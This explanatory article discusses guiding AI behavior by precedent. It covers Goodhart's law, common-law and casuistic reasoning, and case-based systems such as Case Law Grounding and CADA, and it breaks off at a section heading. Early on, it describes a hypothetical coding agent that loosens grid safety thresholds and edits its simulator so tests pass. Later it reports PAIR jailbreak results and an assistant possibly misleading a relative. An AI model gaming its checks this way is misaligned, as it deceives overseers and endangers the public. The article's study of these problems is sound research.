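# Guiding AI behavior by precedent from human rulings on novel cases

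## What it means to guide an AI by precedent

Guiding an AI by precedent means that people decide hard questions about its behavior one at a time, as they arise, and the AI applies those decisions to similar situations later. Courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States work this way. So did the casuists, moral theologians who reasoned from settled examples. In the more familiar approach to AI, developers decide what the system should aim at and write it down or train it in before letting people use the system.

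### Objectives fixed in advance

A developer who wants a machine to pursue a goal needs a measurable version of that goal. The measurable version, $\hat{r}$, is a proxy: it stands in for what the developer really wants, $r^*$, which nobody has written down, and it can differ from it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, annotators compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is then trained to produce outputs that get a high score, $\hat{r}$, from this second model.

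Even a fairly good proxy tends to stop tracking its target once it is strongly optimized, which is known as Goodhart's law. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a worked example. Before optimization, a system answers a prompt with A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. The answers' true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The proxy gives a weight of 0.6 to true acceptability and 0.4 to an irrelevant feature that C has in abundance, so A, B and C score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. This proxy works on everyday outputs because it ranks A above B and C rarely appears. But a system that always picks the highest-scoring answer will always pick C, the least acceptable one, and average acceptability falls from about 0.74 to 0.4.

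The effect also appears in real training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that optimizing against an imperfect reward model eventually lowers performance as measured by a stronger reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that hard optimization moves a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), however, optimizing a proxy stays useful in the settings it studies when the true goal has a heavier tail than the error, which roughly means that extreme scores come from real quality more often than from mistakes. A developer will seldom know beforehand whether this condition holds.

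Why not patch the proxy? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, and it edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Developers could close either loophole once they had seen it, but there are too many to list ahead of time. The paper turns this into a lower bound on how much information $\hat{r}$ must carry about $r^*$ if a very capable agent is to stay above a safety threshold:

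$$I(r^*;\hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\, D$$

Here $p$ is the best chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome, and $D$ grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a single safe outcome. Any given outcome will probably be unattainable, so $1/p$ is large and the designer has to supply a long list of fallbacks. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest millions or billions of outcomes, each taking perhaps terabytes to specify.

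The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome can't be inferred from the value of another, and precedent could not work under that assumption. A second version allows known groups of outcomes to share a value, and the bound keeps the same form. According to the paper, the number of fallbacks can stay just as large, but only under further simplifying assumptions. The result is therefore a strong warning about objectives fixed in advance, but a weaker one about systems that generalize well from examples.

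The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described an older difficulty, unrelated to optimization. He held that anyone who writes rules for the future has two handicaps, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim." *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) applies the point to AI. The first handicap is that rule-writers cannot foresee every situation. The second is more fundamental, because people often have not settled what they want in a situation they have never met. When they haven't, $r^*$ has no value there yet for a proxy to capture.

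### Deferral, and why it needs precedent

Deferral means referring a value question to humans instead of settling it with a fixed objective. The bound above covers only objectives that a designer specifies once, before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues propose, as a possible remedy, that the agent keep learning what people want by receiving the designer's feedback on its behavior, asking the designer about outcomes it is unsure of, and gathering further evidence from its surroundings. They leave open when this would prevent catastrophe. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) note in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, similarly requires an agent to ask for clarification in some cases.

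Asking a person about every unclear case does not scale. Caputo lists the prohibitive cost of extending human feedback to every novel circumstance among the main obstacles to RLHF. Suppose a home assistant serves a million households, and each has one unclear situation a week. At ten minutes per decision, answering them all would occupy more than 4,000 people full time. Many answers would still come too late, because the household needs them immediately. Two families with the same problem might also get opposite answers from different people, for no reason either family could see.

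People have to be able to rule once and have that ruling count in deciding later cases, as a precedent. Reusing rulings makes it practical for the AI to defer to people, but the difficulty shifts to judging whether a new situation is enough like the old one. Something has to make that judgment, without a human checking it at the time, whenever the AI reuses a ruling.

### The precedent cycle

An AI assistant cares for an elderly man who lives at home. He falls and asks the assistant not to tell his daughter, and its instructions don't cover this. This is a case, meaning a concrete situation in which it is unclear or disputed what the AI should do. The cycle begins when a case arises and the system flags it instead of guessing.

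The next step is to describe the case. Lawyers and computer scientists often do this by listing its factors, which are features that count for one outcome or the other. Four factors matter in this example.

| Factor | Counts for | In the first case? |
|---|---|---|
| S1: he asked for secrecy | staying silent | yes |
| S2: he is competent to decide | staying silent | yes |
| T1: there is a health risk | telling her | yes |
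| T2: the daughter asks directly | telling her | no |

Describing a case involves judging what matters. This description leaves out whether he hit his head and whether he also fell last month, and a missing feature can affect the ruling only by accident. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, asked legal experts which features would change their view of how a chatbot should answer a request for legal advice. For a mobile-game company's question about its legal strategy, the experts wanted to know whether minors played the games and whether the advertisers were also collecting data, neither of which the question mentioned.

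A human judge, who may be one person or a panel, then rules, with or without giving reasons. In the first case the ruling is "stay silent, because he asked." Someone stores the ruling and the description in the case base, the collection of decided cases. Feng and colleagues warn that a case makes a weak precedent if it lacks key details or if people do not care much about the outcome.

From then on, the generalizer, which may be a program with explicit rules or a learned model, applies past rulings to new cases. Chen and Zhang's *Case Law Grounding* (2023) splits this work into finding past cases that might be relevant, selecting the actual precedents among them, and using those to reach a judgment. People carry out these steps in one version of the method, and a language model does in another. Sometimes the work is easy. If another competent man falls, runs a similar health risk and asks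 for the same secrecy, the assistant stays silent.

Then the man's daughter phones and asks whether he has fallen. S1, S2 and T1 are all present, and now T2 is too. The stated reason, "because he asked," still holds. But the assistant now faces a direct question, so to keep quiet it may have to refuse to answer or mislead her, which the judge in the first case never had to weigh. The generalizer could extend the old ruling to cover the call, distinguish it, or send the case back to a human judge. Distinguishing a ruling means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters, and legal theorists have formal rules for when this is allowed. If the judge now rules "tell her," the case base holds two decisions, which together imply that the man's request is enough reason to keep quiet until his daughter asks.

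How the system works in practice depends on how readily it sends cases back to humans. If it sends back nearly all of them, it has largely gone back to pure deferral. If it sends back almost none, the generalizer is making new value judgments and treating them as applications of old ones, and a learned generalizer may itself turn out to be a proxy. Kolt and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AI systems could not yet effectively make the complex normative judgments that analogy from precedent requires. Models have improved quickly since then, so this may be out of date, but it is still a reason to want a reliable way to return cases to humans.

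### Common-law precedent

Caputo borrows an old dictionary definition of a precedent as an earlier case "taken as an example or rule for subsequent cases." In his simplified picture, a judge with a new dispute, such as a slip-and-fall case, looks first to statutes and constitutions and then to earlier decisions. She looks for the pattern in those decisions and extends it to the new facts. She gives her reasons, and later judges use her decision in the same way. When the earlier decisions support several patterns equally well, she has to choose between them on grounds of justice or policy.

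The doctrine of *stare decisis*, Latin for standing by what has been decided, binds lower courts to the decisions of higher ones and, more loosely, a court to its own past decisions. The contract scholar Patrick Atiyah, whom Caputo quotes, considered it central to a system of precedent that judges must follow some decisions they disagree with. This constraint has limits. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which ended the constitutional right to abortion in the United States, the majority of the Supreme Court called adherence to precedent a "norm but not an inexorable command," and the dissenters accused it of abandoning *stare decisis*.

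Some civil-law countries, where codes are the main source of law, have a milder doctrine called *jurisprudence constante*, under which a single decision carries little weight but a long series of similar ones guides later courts. Designers of an AI system can choose between the same two doctrines. Under *stare decisis*, one panel's ruling of "stay silent" would govern the next similar fall, while under *jurisprudence constante* it would carry little weight until other panels had reached the same result.

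Common-law countries have written rules too, and precedent partly serves to settle what those rules leave unclear. Hart thought that any rule in ordinary language has a core of clear applications and a fringe of doubtful ones. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but it may or may not cover a bicycle or an ambulance. At the fringe, in his view, the judge makes "a fresh choice between open alternatives," which later judges can then use. Kolt and colleagues see this as an advantage over the documents that AI companies write to govern their models. Disputes test legal rules against actual facts, and the law becomes more detailed as precedent accumulates. The companies' documents have traditionally been short and offered few worked applications, though Kolt and colleagues add that they are getting longer.

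Caputo finds another advantage of precedent in both the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on analogy and the project of Feng and colleagues. People can often agree on a case even when they can't agree on a principle. A panel might disagree about whether autonomy outranks safety but still agree unanimously that the assistant should respect the man's request about the fall.

### Casuistry and Pascal's charge

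The casuists took the same approach to morality, without a court to enforce it. *The Abuse of Casuistry* (Jonsen and Toulmin, 1990) traces the method from antiquity to its peak in the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries and its fall into disrepute from the mid-seventeenth. Both Catholics and Protestants practiced it, and William Perkins's *A Case of Conscience* (1592) founded a Puritan branch.

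A casuist starts from paradigm cases, in which the right answer is clear, and compares the new case with them. Jonsen's essay *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics* divides this procedure into three parts. "Morphology" is working out the structure of the case and the kinds of argument that any case of its sort calls for. "Taxonomy" is placing it in a series of similar cases, so that its similarities to and differences from the paradigm guide the verdict. "Kinetics" is understanding how one case changes the way others are judged, as when unusual circumstances turn a marginal case into a new paradigm. For the man who fell, one paradigm might be a competent adult with a bruise who wants privacy, where the assistant should clearly stay silent. Another might be a confused man bleeding from the head, where it should plainly call for help. The casuist then judges how close this fall is to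 each.

A paradigm gets its authority from the agreement of almost everyone who considers it, whereas a common-law precedent binds because a court set it, even if the next judge thinks it mistaken.

Blaise Pascal attacked casuistry in his *Provincial Letters*, eighteen polemics written under a pseudonym in 1656 and 1657 to defend the theologian Antoine Arnauld. He criticized Jesuit moralists, including Étienne Bauny, whom he held up as an example of laxity. He charged that their casuistry could excuse anything, at least for people of rank. A "remorseful" aristocrat, he said, could confess a sin, commit it again the next day, give generously to the church and return to confess again, confident that the penance would be nominal. Casuistry still had this reputation in 1738, when Viscount Bolingbroke wrote that it "destroys, by distinctions and exceptions, all morality."

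Probabilism, a doctrine of the period, shows how a body of careful judgments could lead to leniency. Bartholomew Medina formulated it in 1577. It allowed a person in doubt to follow an opinion with respectable authority behind it, even when the opposite opinion was more probable. Once enough theologians have written on enough cases, a respectable one has usually permitted something close to what a person wants to do. Because a single favorable authority is enough, the result can be lenient even if everyone involved is honest.

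Jonsen and Toulmin answer that the fault lay in the abuse of casuistry, not in casuistry itself. Gaffney, in a review of *The Abuse of Casuistry*, traces their interest to their work on a project, sponsored by Congress, to find ethical guidelines for research on human subjects. He thinks the best historical chapters are those that show how casuists modified moral views about usury, equivocation and killing to avenge an insult. But he doubts that "casuistry" is the right name for what Jonsen and Toulmin defend.

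Their answer is fair as history, but it does not refute the charge, because reasoning by analogy does not by itself distinguish use from abuse. When the man's daughter calls, the assistant could keep his secret by equivocating, which means misleading her without saying anything strictly false. A large case base might well contain a ruling that allowed an evasive answer to a relative. If one such ruling is enough to permit the evasion, the assistant is in the position of Pascal's confessor, and every lenient ruling people add makes the next excuse easier to find. Requiring the generalizer to also answer opposing precedents would help, as would sending the call back to a human judge.

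## Systems that decide new cases from past rulings

Researchers have built two main kinds of systems that decide new cases from past rulings. One kind stores the rulings and looks up the relevant ones for each new case. The other learns from past cases in advance and then decides new cases without looking up the old ones.

### Early machine ethics

Both approaches are older than large language models. In the 1990s Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley wrote Truth-Teller, a program that compared pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell someone the truth. It listed the reasons the two dilemmas shared and those that distinguished them. SIROCCO, a later program by McLaren, used the published decisions of an ethics board for American engineers. Given a new case, it suggested which of the board's past cases and which provisions of the engineers' code were relevant, but like Truth-Teller, it did not reach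 a verdict.

Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen built MedEthEx in the mid-2000s to answer a single question, whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. They gave the program ethicists' verdicts on a few training cases, with numbers for how far each option satisfied or violated duties such as respecting the patient's autonomy and avoiding harm. The program derived a general rule that fitted those verdicts and applied it to new cases.

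People had to write a formal description of each case before any of the three programs could use it. A language model can read a case in ordinary words, so it can work with a large collection of past decisions that nobody has coded by hand.

### Looking up past rulings

*Case Law Grounding*, which Chen and Zhang presented at a conference in August 2025, tests whether people and language models make better decisions from precedents than from written guidelines. Its method has three steps.

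The retrieval step uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program fetches the past cases whose embeddings are closest to the new case's (15 in the main experiments). Close embeddings are only a rough sign that two cases are alike in the ways that matter.

In the selection step, a person or a language model marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as not applying. A past case counts as a precedent if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision in the new case. Marking a case as not applying is a simple form of distinguishing. When a language model does this, it considers one past case at a time, along with the moderator's or rater's decision, and answers "relevant" or "not relevant."

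The last step is a vote. If $P$ is the set of selected precedents and $y_i$ is the decision in precedent $i$, the new decision is the most common one:

$$\hat{y} = \operatorname{mode}\{\,y_i : i \in P\,\}$$

The precedent nearest to the new case breaks any tie.

Suppose the elderly man's daughter phones to ask whether he has fallen, and the system retrieves six earlier rulings. The selector rejects three. The assistant follows the majority of the other three, which all count equally. Two are "stay silent" and one is "tell her," so the assistant stays silent. The daughter's direct question can change the result only if it leads the selector to reject rulings in which nobody asked.

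The method also decides every case. If the selector rejects all the retrieved cases, the tie-breaking rule still applies, and the method follows the nearest one. A system that defers to humans should instead leave the decision to them, because an empty set of precedents is a good sign that the case is new.

### How precedents compared with written guidelines

Chen and Zhang's experiments covered two tasks. One was deciding whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities: r/Coronavirus, r/Games and r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A decision counted as correct if it matched what the moderators had done. The other task was rating the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. The correct answer was the rounded average rating from either people who had been targets of toxic posts or people who had only seen them.

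The researchers recruited 35 Reddit users for the moderation task and 60 crowd workers for the toxicity task, matching them to the five groups. Some worked from written guidelines and others from precedents. The study's language model, GPT-4 Turbo, also did the tasks both ways. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from using precedents instead of guidelines.

| Group | People deciding | Language model deciding |
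|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: seen, not targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity: seen and targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

The gains are large for both people and the model, but the human evidence is limited. The researchers divided the cases into batches of ten, and people judged one batch from r/Coronavirus, two from r/Games and three from r/AmItheAsshole. The largest human gain, on r/Coronavirus, is therefore based on only ten comments. A standard correction for testing five groups would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01. Three of the model's four significant results would still pass, while the significant human results have p-values between 0.010 and 0.045.

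The guidelines were also at a disadvantage on the toxicity task. Both groups of raters got the same list of rules, adapted from the original dataset's instructions, whereas each group's precedents included its own past ratings, which showed how it used the five-point scale. This is a real strength of precedents, but guidelines written for each group might have conveyed some of the same information.

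A more serious limit for guiding AI is that the test did not deliberately include novel cases. The researchers shuffled each dataset, took 10% of it as precedents and used another 10% for testing. A typical test comment therefore came from the same community as its precedents and covered similar topics. The results show that past decisions help reproduce more decisions of the same kind. To learn about novel cases, researchers would have to leave a whole type of dispute out of the precedents and test on it, or test only on disputes that arose after the last precedent.

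Chen and Zhang simulated smaller retrieval windows by ignoring any selected precedent outside the nearest 1, 3, 5 or 10. They found no consistent relation between window size and accuracy, although the paper's abstract calls larger windows beneficial. Accuracy leveled off in most groups, in some with only three or five cases, but in r/Games it was still improving at ten. Very small windows gave erratic results, probably because one misleading precedent can then decide the outcome.

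The paper also plots an upper limit on accuracy, which assumes that the selector always picks the best precedent available. With small windows, even this perfect selector sometimes fails because none of the retrieved cases has the right outcome. With larger windows, it reaches perfect accuracy more consistently. This offers limited reassurance for the moderation task, which has only two possible decisions. A window of 15 past comments will usually include some that moderators kept and some that they removed, so the perfect selector can find a precedent for whichever decision is right.

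### Precedents as examples and as binding decisions

After marking which past cases applied, people in the precedent condition also gave their own verdict on each case, which could depart from the precedents they had selected. This let the researchers compare outcomes determined by the selected precedents with verdicts that used those precedents only as examples.

In the four groups where precedents had helped, they helped only when they were binding. When people were free to depart from the precedents, their verdicts were not significantly more accurate than those of people working from guidelines. These participants could apparently recognize which earlier comments resembled a new one, but lost much of the benefit when they judged the new comment for themselves. Courts make a similar assumption when they require judges to follow decisions they would not have made themselves.

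These results warrant caution for two reasons. First, the reported tests compare each way of using precedents with the guidelines, but don't compare those ways directly with each other. In samples this small, one comparison can be significant and another not, just by chance. Second, accuracy meant agreement with the moderators or raters whose earlier decisions supplied the precedents, so a rule that forces people to follow those decisions has a built-in advantage. If the moderators had been unfair to some kinds of comment, binding precedents would have reproduced that unfairness more faithfully.

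The pattern was reversed on r/AmItheAsshole, where binding precedents brought no significant gain, but people who read the past cases and then decided freely were 20 points more accurate than people using the guidelines. Chen and Zhang suggest that precedents may have less ambiguity to resolve in this community because its moderators tend to be lenient even in ambiguous cases, such as when they suspect a story is made up. They say they don't have enough results to examine this fully. Their suggestion might explain why binding precedents helped less, but not why examples helped so much. Perhaps readers picked up a general attitude from the examples that a vote among individual cases could not express. If so, a designer can't assume that binding precedents are always the better choice.

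The researchers could not run this comparison with the language model because the precedents did not all fit in one prompt. Current models accept much longer prompts, so someone could now test whether a model, like most of the human groups, does better when precedents are binding.

### Building a case base from scratch

Chen and Zhang could use decisions that Reddit's moderators had already made. No such record of decisions exists for most questions about how an AI should behave. Feng and colleagues designed a process for creating one and tried it first on requests for legal advice.

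They started with 33 seed cases. According to the project's University of Washington page, these came partly from the Reddit community r/legaladvice and partly from case studies and court cases known to a practicing attorney on the team. In one, a person's houseguest has hit them and refuses to leave the apartment. In another, someone who owns shares in a large bookseller has been invited to join the board of a local bookstore.

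In August 2023 the researchers held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, mostly practicing lawyers in the United States and Britain. For each seed case the experts considered five kinds of response:

- a warning that the question may violate the chatbot's content policy
- a refusal that recommends a professional
- a general answer
- a specific answer that cites relevant facts and laws
- a follow-up question

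Experts were to accept a response if they had no concerns about a member of the public receiving it. They then explained which features of the case their choice depended on. These features serve as factors, although an expert might name one without deciding which response it favors.

GPT-4 next wrote variations of each seed case by changing one feature at a time. For the mobile-game company that asked about its legal strategy, one feature was what its advertisers did with data. In one version the advertisers collected no data, in another they collected it separately, and in a third they shared it with the company. These variations could show a human judge where the right response changes. If people accept a specific answer in the first two versions but not the third, data sharing is probably what matters to them.

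Finally, members of the public were to rate each possible response from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it was, how likely it was to harm them, and how likely it was to harm others who asked the same question. They could also correct the generated cases, some of which made little sense. The project page describes this stage as a pilot and gives no results. It also leaves for future work how to choose which stored cases to retrieve for a new question and how to turn the ratings into a response. Case Repositories therefore gives a detailed proposal for collecting rulings and reports carrying out the expert stage, but it offers no evidence yet that an AI behaves better with the resulting case base. Caputo suggests generating cases from general principles that people have chosen, so that their rulings show what they mean by those principles. He too says that experiments are needed.

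Generated variations can fill gaps between known cases, but they are unlikely to cover a new kind of problem because the model changes features that the experts have already named. If no expert thinks to ask whether the person seeking advice is in danger at home, no variation will include that question. To bring in new material, Feng and colleagues want to add questions without a close precedent to the repository as they arrive.

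### Training on cases

A repository is separate from the model that uses it, which Feng and colleagues count as an advantage because many different models can use the same cases. The separation also makes the system easier to correct, since people can see which precedents led to a decision and delete a bad ruling. Once a developer has trained a model on a set of rulings, it is much harder to trace an answer to one of them or to remove that ruling's influence. However, a model trained this way doesn't depend on a search that might miss the relevant case.

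Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, studied training of this kind. They began with deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training a model to reason about detailed written safety rules before it answers. They worried that a model trained this way would apply the rules too rigidly. For example, an instructor might want students to attack a simple website the instructor hosts for the class, and a model with the rule "refuse all cyberattack generation" would probably refuse to help. The researchers replaced the detailed rules with a few short ones and added example cases.

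They first tried this without training, by putting the material in the prompt. In all three models tested, short rules with cases led to fewer harmful answers than detailed rules did. But adding either kind of material usually made the two LLaMA models more vulnerable to attack, perhaps because having more to reason about gives an attacker more to exploit. Against PAIR, a technique in which a second language model keeps rewording a harmful request until the target complies, the smaller LLaMA model complied 44% of the time with nothing added, 78% with detailed rules and 72% with short rules and cases.

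The researchers then trained two small models, each with about eight billion parameters. Their own method, case-augmented deliberative alignment (CADA), uses reinforcement learning. The model receives a harmful request together with the short rules and example cases, reasons about it and responds. Its reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if it complies} \\ \phantom{-}0 & \text{if it refuses without reasoning} \\ \phantom{-}1 & \text{if it refuses and gives reasoning} \end{cases}$$

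A penalty for moving too far from the original model discourages the trained model from refusing everything. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model complied with under the PAIR attack.

| Training | LLaMA-3-8B | Deepthought-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 44% | 84% |
| Reasoning from detailed rules | 38% | 80% |
| Reasoning from short rules and cases | 30% | 79% |
| CADA | 20% | 76% |

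CADA more than halved the LLaMA model's failures, but Deepthought still complied about three times in four. In a test of excessive caution, the share of harmless requests answered rose slightly for both models, from 88.0% to 89.1% and from 88.8% to 91.2%. The test had 250 requests, so the first gain is about three extra answers.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the cases, because the main comparison both shortens the rules and adds examples, and no experiment tests short rules alone. Jin and colleagues suggest that long rules hurt by drawing the model's attention to the listed hazards and away from unlisted ones. Short rules might avoid that problem without any cases.

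These cases also don't contain human rulings on disputed questions. The researchers wrote or selected some, and the models generated others, to illustrate safe behavior. The model should refuse every request in CADA's training set, so the training never required it to weigh one precedent against another. The reward also checks only that some reasoning is present, so bad reasoning would earn the same reward as good reasoning, although the researchers found that the reasoning was generally sound when the model refused. CADA suggests that examples can usefully supplement safety training, but it does not test whether a trained model can apply a human ruling to a new dispute.

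### Court decisions as a ready-made case base

Neither CADA nor Case Repositories had a large stock of human rulings. Courts have been producing such rulings for centuries, and some legal scholars propose using them. Nay's *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information* treats law mainly as a source of data about what people want. Contracts and the standards for interpreting them show how people communicate goals that they cannot fully specify, while public law records what a society wants its members not to do. An AI could learn from both even if no one could enforce the law against it.

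In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) wants law to act as a "coach" for AI and not just as an "umpire" that penalizes bad behavior. He argues that court decisions suit machine learning because they supply many authoritative examples of general principles applied to particular facts. The analogies that courts have accepted and rejected could also help an AI decide how to treat unfamiliar situations. He writes that AI systems can correctly apply the law to many real situations, though they do not yet outperform skilled human lawyers at interpreting it.

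Boeglin also argues that lawyers agree about what is legal more than people agree about what is ethical, so a model's answers are easier to grade on legality than on ethics. He cites a figure that American appeals courts affirm more than 90% of the district court decisions they review. The figure overstates the agreement, because appeals courts often defer to the trial judge and affirm decisions they might not have reached themselves. His argument from legitimacy is stronger. In a democracy, law has been through a political process, unlike a company's list of values, and people may accept a model's refusal more readily when it rests on law.

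Law has well-known faults, and an AI that learned from it would learn those too. Boeglin argues that the law should be reformed for everyone, and that any alternative would have more trouble winning acceptance. But courts have corrected many of their mistakes, and a model that learns from old decisions needs information about which ones no longer count.

Existing decisions also often answer a different question from the one an AI faces, because a court usually decides after the fact whether someone is liable or guilty. A defendant may win because the claim came too late or the evidence was weak, and a model that took the judgment as approval of the defendant's conduct would misread it. Even conduct that a court has clearly ruled lawful may not be the best choice. When the elderly man asks the assistant to keep his fall secret, the law may well permit the assistant either to tell his daughter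 or to stay silent.

Boeglin accepts that law covers what people must not do more fully than how to choose among permitted options. He replies that an AI will usually be acting for someone. Among other things, he suggests that where the law gives no guidance, the AI should follow that person's known or predicted views, or ask a human when it can. Predicting those views would bring back the generalizer's problems, but asking would produce a new ruling that the system could store. A case base of court decisions would therefore still need rulings made specifically for AI.

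Nay would reserve the setting of new legal precedent, in a broad sense that includes legislation and agency rules, for democratic institutions, so that the law continues to reflect human views. A designer who applied the same principle to an AI's case base would have to keep the system's own decisions out of it. Otherwise, if the assistant extended an old ruling to cover the daughter's call, that extension could become the precedent for the next call, and after enough steps the assistant would be following rulings that no human had given.

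## Working out what a ruling decided

To apply a ruling to a new case, an assistant has to know what the ruling covers, and it can rarely tell from the wording alone. When the elderly man fell and asked the assistant not to tell his daughter, the human judge ruled "stay silent, because he asked." That ruling could cover falls, medical facts, secrets of any kind, or only what people confide to this particular assistant. The table shows which later events each reading would cover, assuming the man is competent and asks for secrecy every time.

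| Reading | He falls again | He stops taking his heart pills | He loses money to a phone scam | He falls, but tells his pharmacy's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | yes | no | no | yes |
| Medical facts | yes | yes | no | yes |
| All secrets | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Any secret, but only with this assistant | yes | yes | yes | no |

All four readings fit the original result, so we can't tell from the result alone which one is right. Caputo sees the same difficulty with AI models, because the patterns in their training data may support several plausible answers to a new case.

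The holding, or *ratio decidendi* (Latin for "the reason for deciding"), is the part of a ruling that later decisions must respect. In *The Ratio Decidendi of a Case*, Simpson (1958) answers a complaint that he had confused two meanings of the term: the rule a judge explicitly gives as the basis for a decision, and the rule that binds later courts. A judge might state one rule and bind later courts to a different one, or state no rule at all.

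### Holdings and passing remarks

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a typical judgment contains the facts, the disputed legal question, the reasoning, a ruling on the question, and the outcome for the parties. Most court cases set no precedent, because the parties agree about the law and disagree only about what happened. The same can be true of an assistant's cases. If the only doubt was whether the man was competent that evening, a finding that he was competent sets no precedent about secrecy.

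Remarks that the decision did not depend on are *obiter dicta*, or dicta for short, and later courts don't have to follow them. Suppose the man had not hit his head, and the judge added, "If he had, the assistant should have called her." This may be good advice, but the judge did not have to decide that question.

In the 1890s the American law professor Eugene Wambaugh proposed a test for separating holdings from dicta. The reader takes a proposition that might be the holding, reverses its meaning, and asks whether the court could still have reached the same decision. If it could, the case is not a precedent for that proposition. The underlying idea dates back at least to 1673, when the English Chief Justice Vaughan set aside opinions that were not necessary to the judgment.

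The test correctly classifies the remark about the head injury as a dictum. The ruling on this fall would have been the same if the judge had believed the opposite, that the assistant should stay silent even after a blow to the head. The remark is still some evidence of what the judge would decide in such a case, and an assistant that has to act at once could reasonably use it.

Wambaugh's test is much less help in choosing among the four readings, because the result depends on how one reverses the proposition. The broad reading, "keep any secret when asked," could be reversed to "keep no secret when asked." The judge could not have accepted that and still ruled for silence, so the broad reading passes, and so do the others. But it could also be reversed to the milder "don't keep every secret when asked," which the judge could accept and still rule for silence about this fall. The broad reading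 then fails, the falls reading fails by the same reasoning, and only a proposition limited to the exact facts survives.

The test also fails when a judge gives two reasons, either of which would have been enough. Suppose the judge ruled for silence both because the man asked for it and because his daughter was on a long flight and could do nothing. Reversing either reason leaves the other to support the ruling, so the test finds no holding.

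### The facts that the judge treated as material

Arthur L. Goodhart, an American who taught law at Cambridge and Oxford, proposed another method in 1930. Goodhart's law is named after his son Charles, whom Megarry's memoir *Arthur Lehman Goodhart* (1997) calls "the economist."

As Megarry summarizes Goodhart's view, lawyers should find the principle of a case by working out which facts the judge treated as material and what the judge decided on those facts. Goodhart thought they should not look for the principle in the rule or the reasons the judge set out. The reasons are useful mainly as a guide to which facts the judge treated as material.

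In the ruling about the fall, the phrase "because he asked" makes the request material. The case description also lists the man's competence and the health risk, so the judge probably considered both. This suggests a holding that the assistant should stay silent when a competent person asks it not to mention a health risk. That holding covers the heart pills but not the phone scam. However, it depends on how the case was described. If the person describing it had written "he fell" instead of "there is a health risk," the same method would have given a holding about falls.

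When a court gave no opinion, Goodhart would treat all the recorded facts as material unless they were plainly irrelevant, which makes the holding much narrower. If the judge had written only "stay silent," the man's age and the fact that it was his daughter might both limit the ruling. A case base consisting mostly of verdicts without reasons would cover very little.

The law professor Lücke considers Goodhart's theory the best explanation of the holding so far, but finds the words "material" and "facts" ambiguous. "Facts" could mean the actual facts of the precedent, which later judges compare with new facts by analogy, or classes of facts, to which judges apply a rule by deduction. Lücke prefers the actual facts, and takes "material" to mean important for justifying the decision. A designer faces a similar choice between storing the man's fall as an example and storing a category such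 as "competent adults with a health risk who ask for secrecy."

### Levels of generality

Julius Stone, a legal scholar who taught in Australia, objected that a lawyer can describe each material fact at many levels of generality. He illustrated this with *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The House of Lords held that the manufacturer could be liable to her even though she had no contract with it.

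The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several accurate descriptions of what harmed the plaintiff in Donoghue v Stevenson: a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use, and something that could cause injury if carelessly made. A holding about beverages would not cover a tin of bad meat, while a holding about articles for human use would cover even a ladder with a cracked rung. The snail in her drink, the manufacturer and the injury can also be redescribed in this way.

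The number of possible holdings grows quickly because these choices multiply. For the ruling about the fall, a short list might look like this:

- what happened: a fall, any accident, any medical matter, or anything private
- who asked: an elderly man, any competent adult, or anyone
- who must not find out: a daughter, any relative, or anyone else
- who must keep the secret: this assistant, or any AI system

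If fact $i$ has $k_i$ possible descriptions, the number of readings is

$$N = \prod_i k_i = 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 72$$

Goodhart's method does not settle which of these 72 readings is right, because all the descriptions are true of the facts that the judge treated as material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same criticism with a case about someone who receives property that a trustee had no right to give away. The court orders her to return it, partly because she did not pay. The material fact could be that she paid nothing, that she paid too little, or that she paid less than the market price. In a later case, a recipient who paid a token sum could keep the property under the first description but not under the others.

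Stone's objection does not make all the readings equally good, because a court's reasoning usually supports one level of generality better than others. The reason "because he asked" applies just as well to a competent woman of forty, so the man's age and sex probably don't matter. It is less clear whether that reason applies to money.

Courts often leave questions like this to later cases. Four years after *Donoghue*, in *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* (1936), the Privy Council applied the decision to woolen underwear that had given a man a skin disease. This settled that *Donoghue* was not limited to food and drink.

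### The rule that the judge stated

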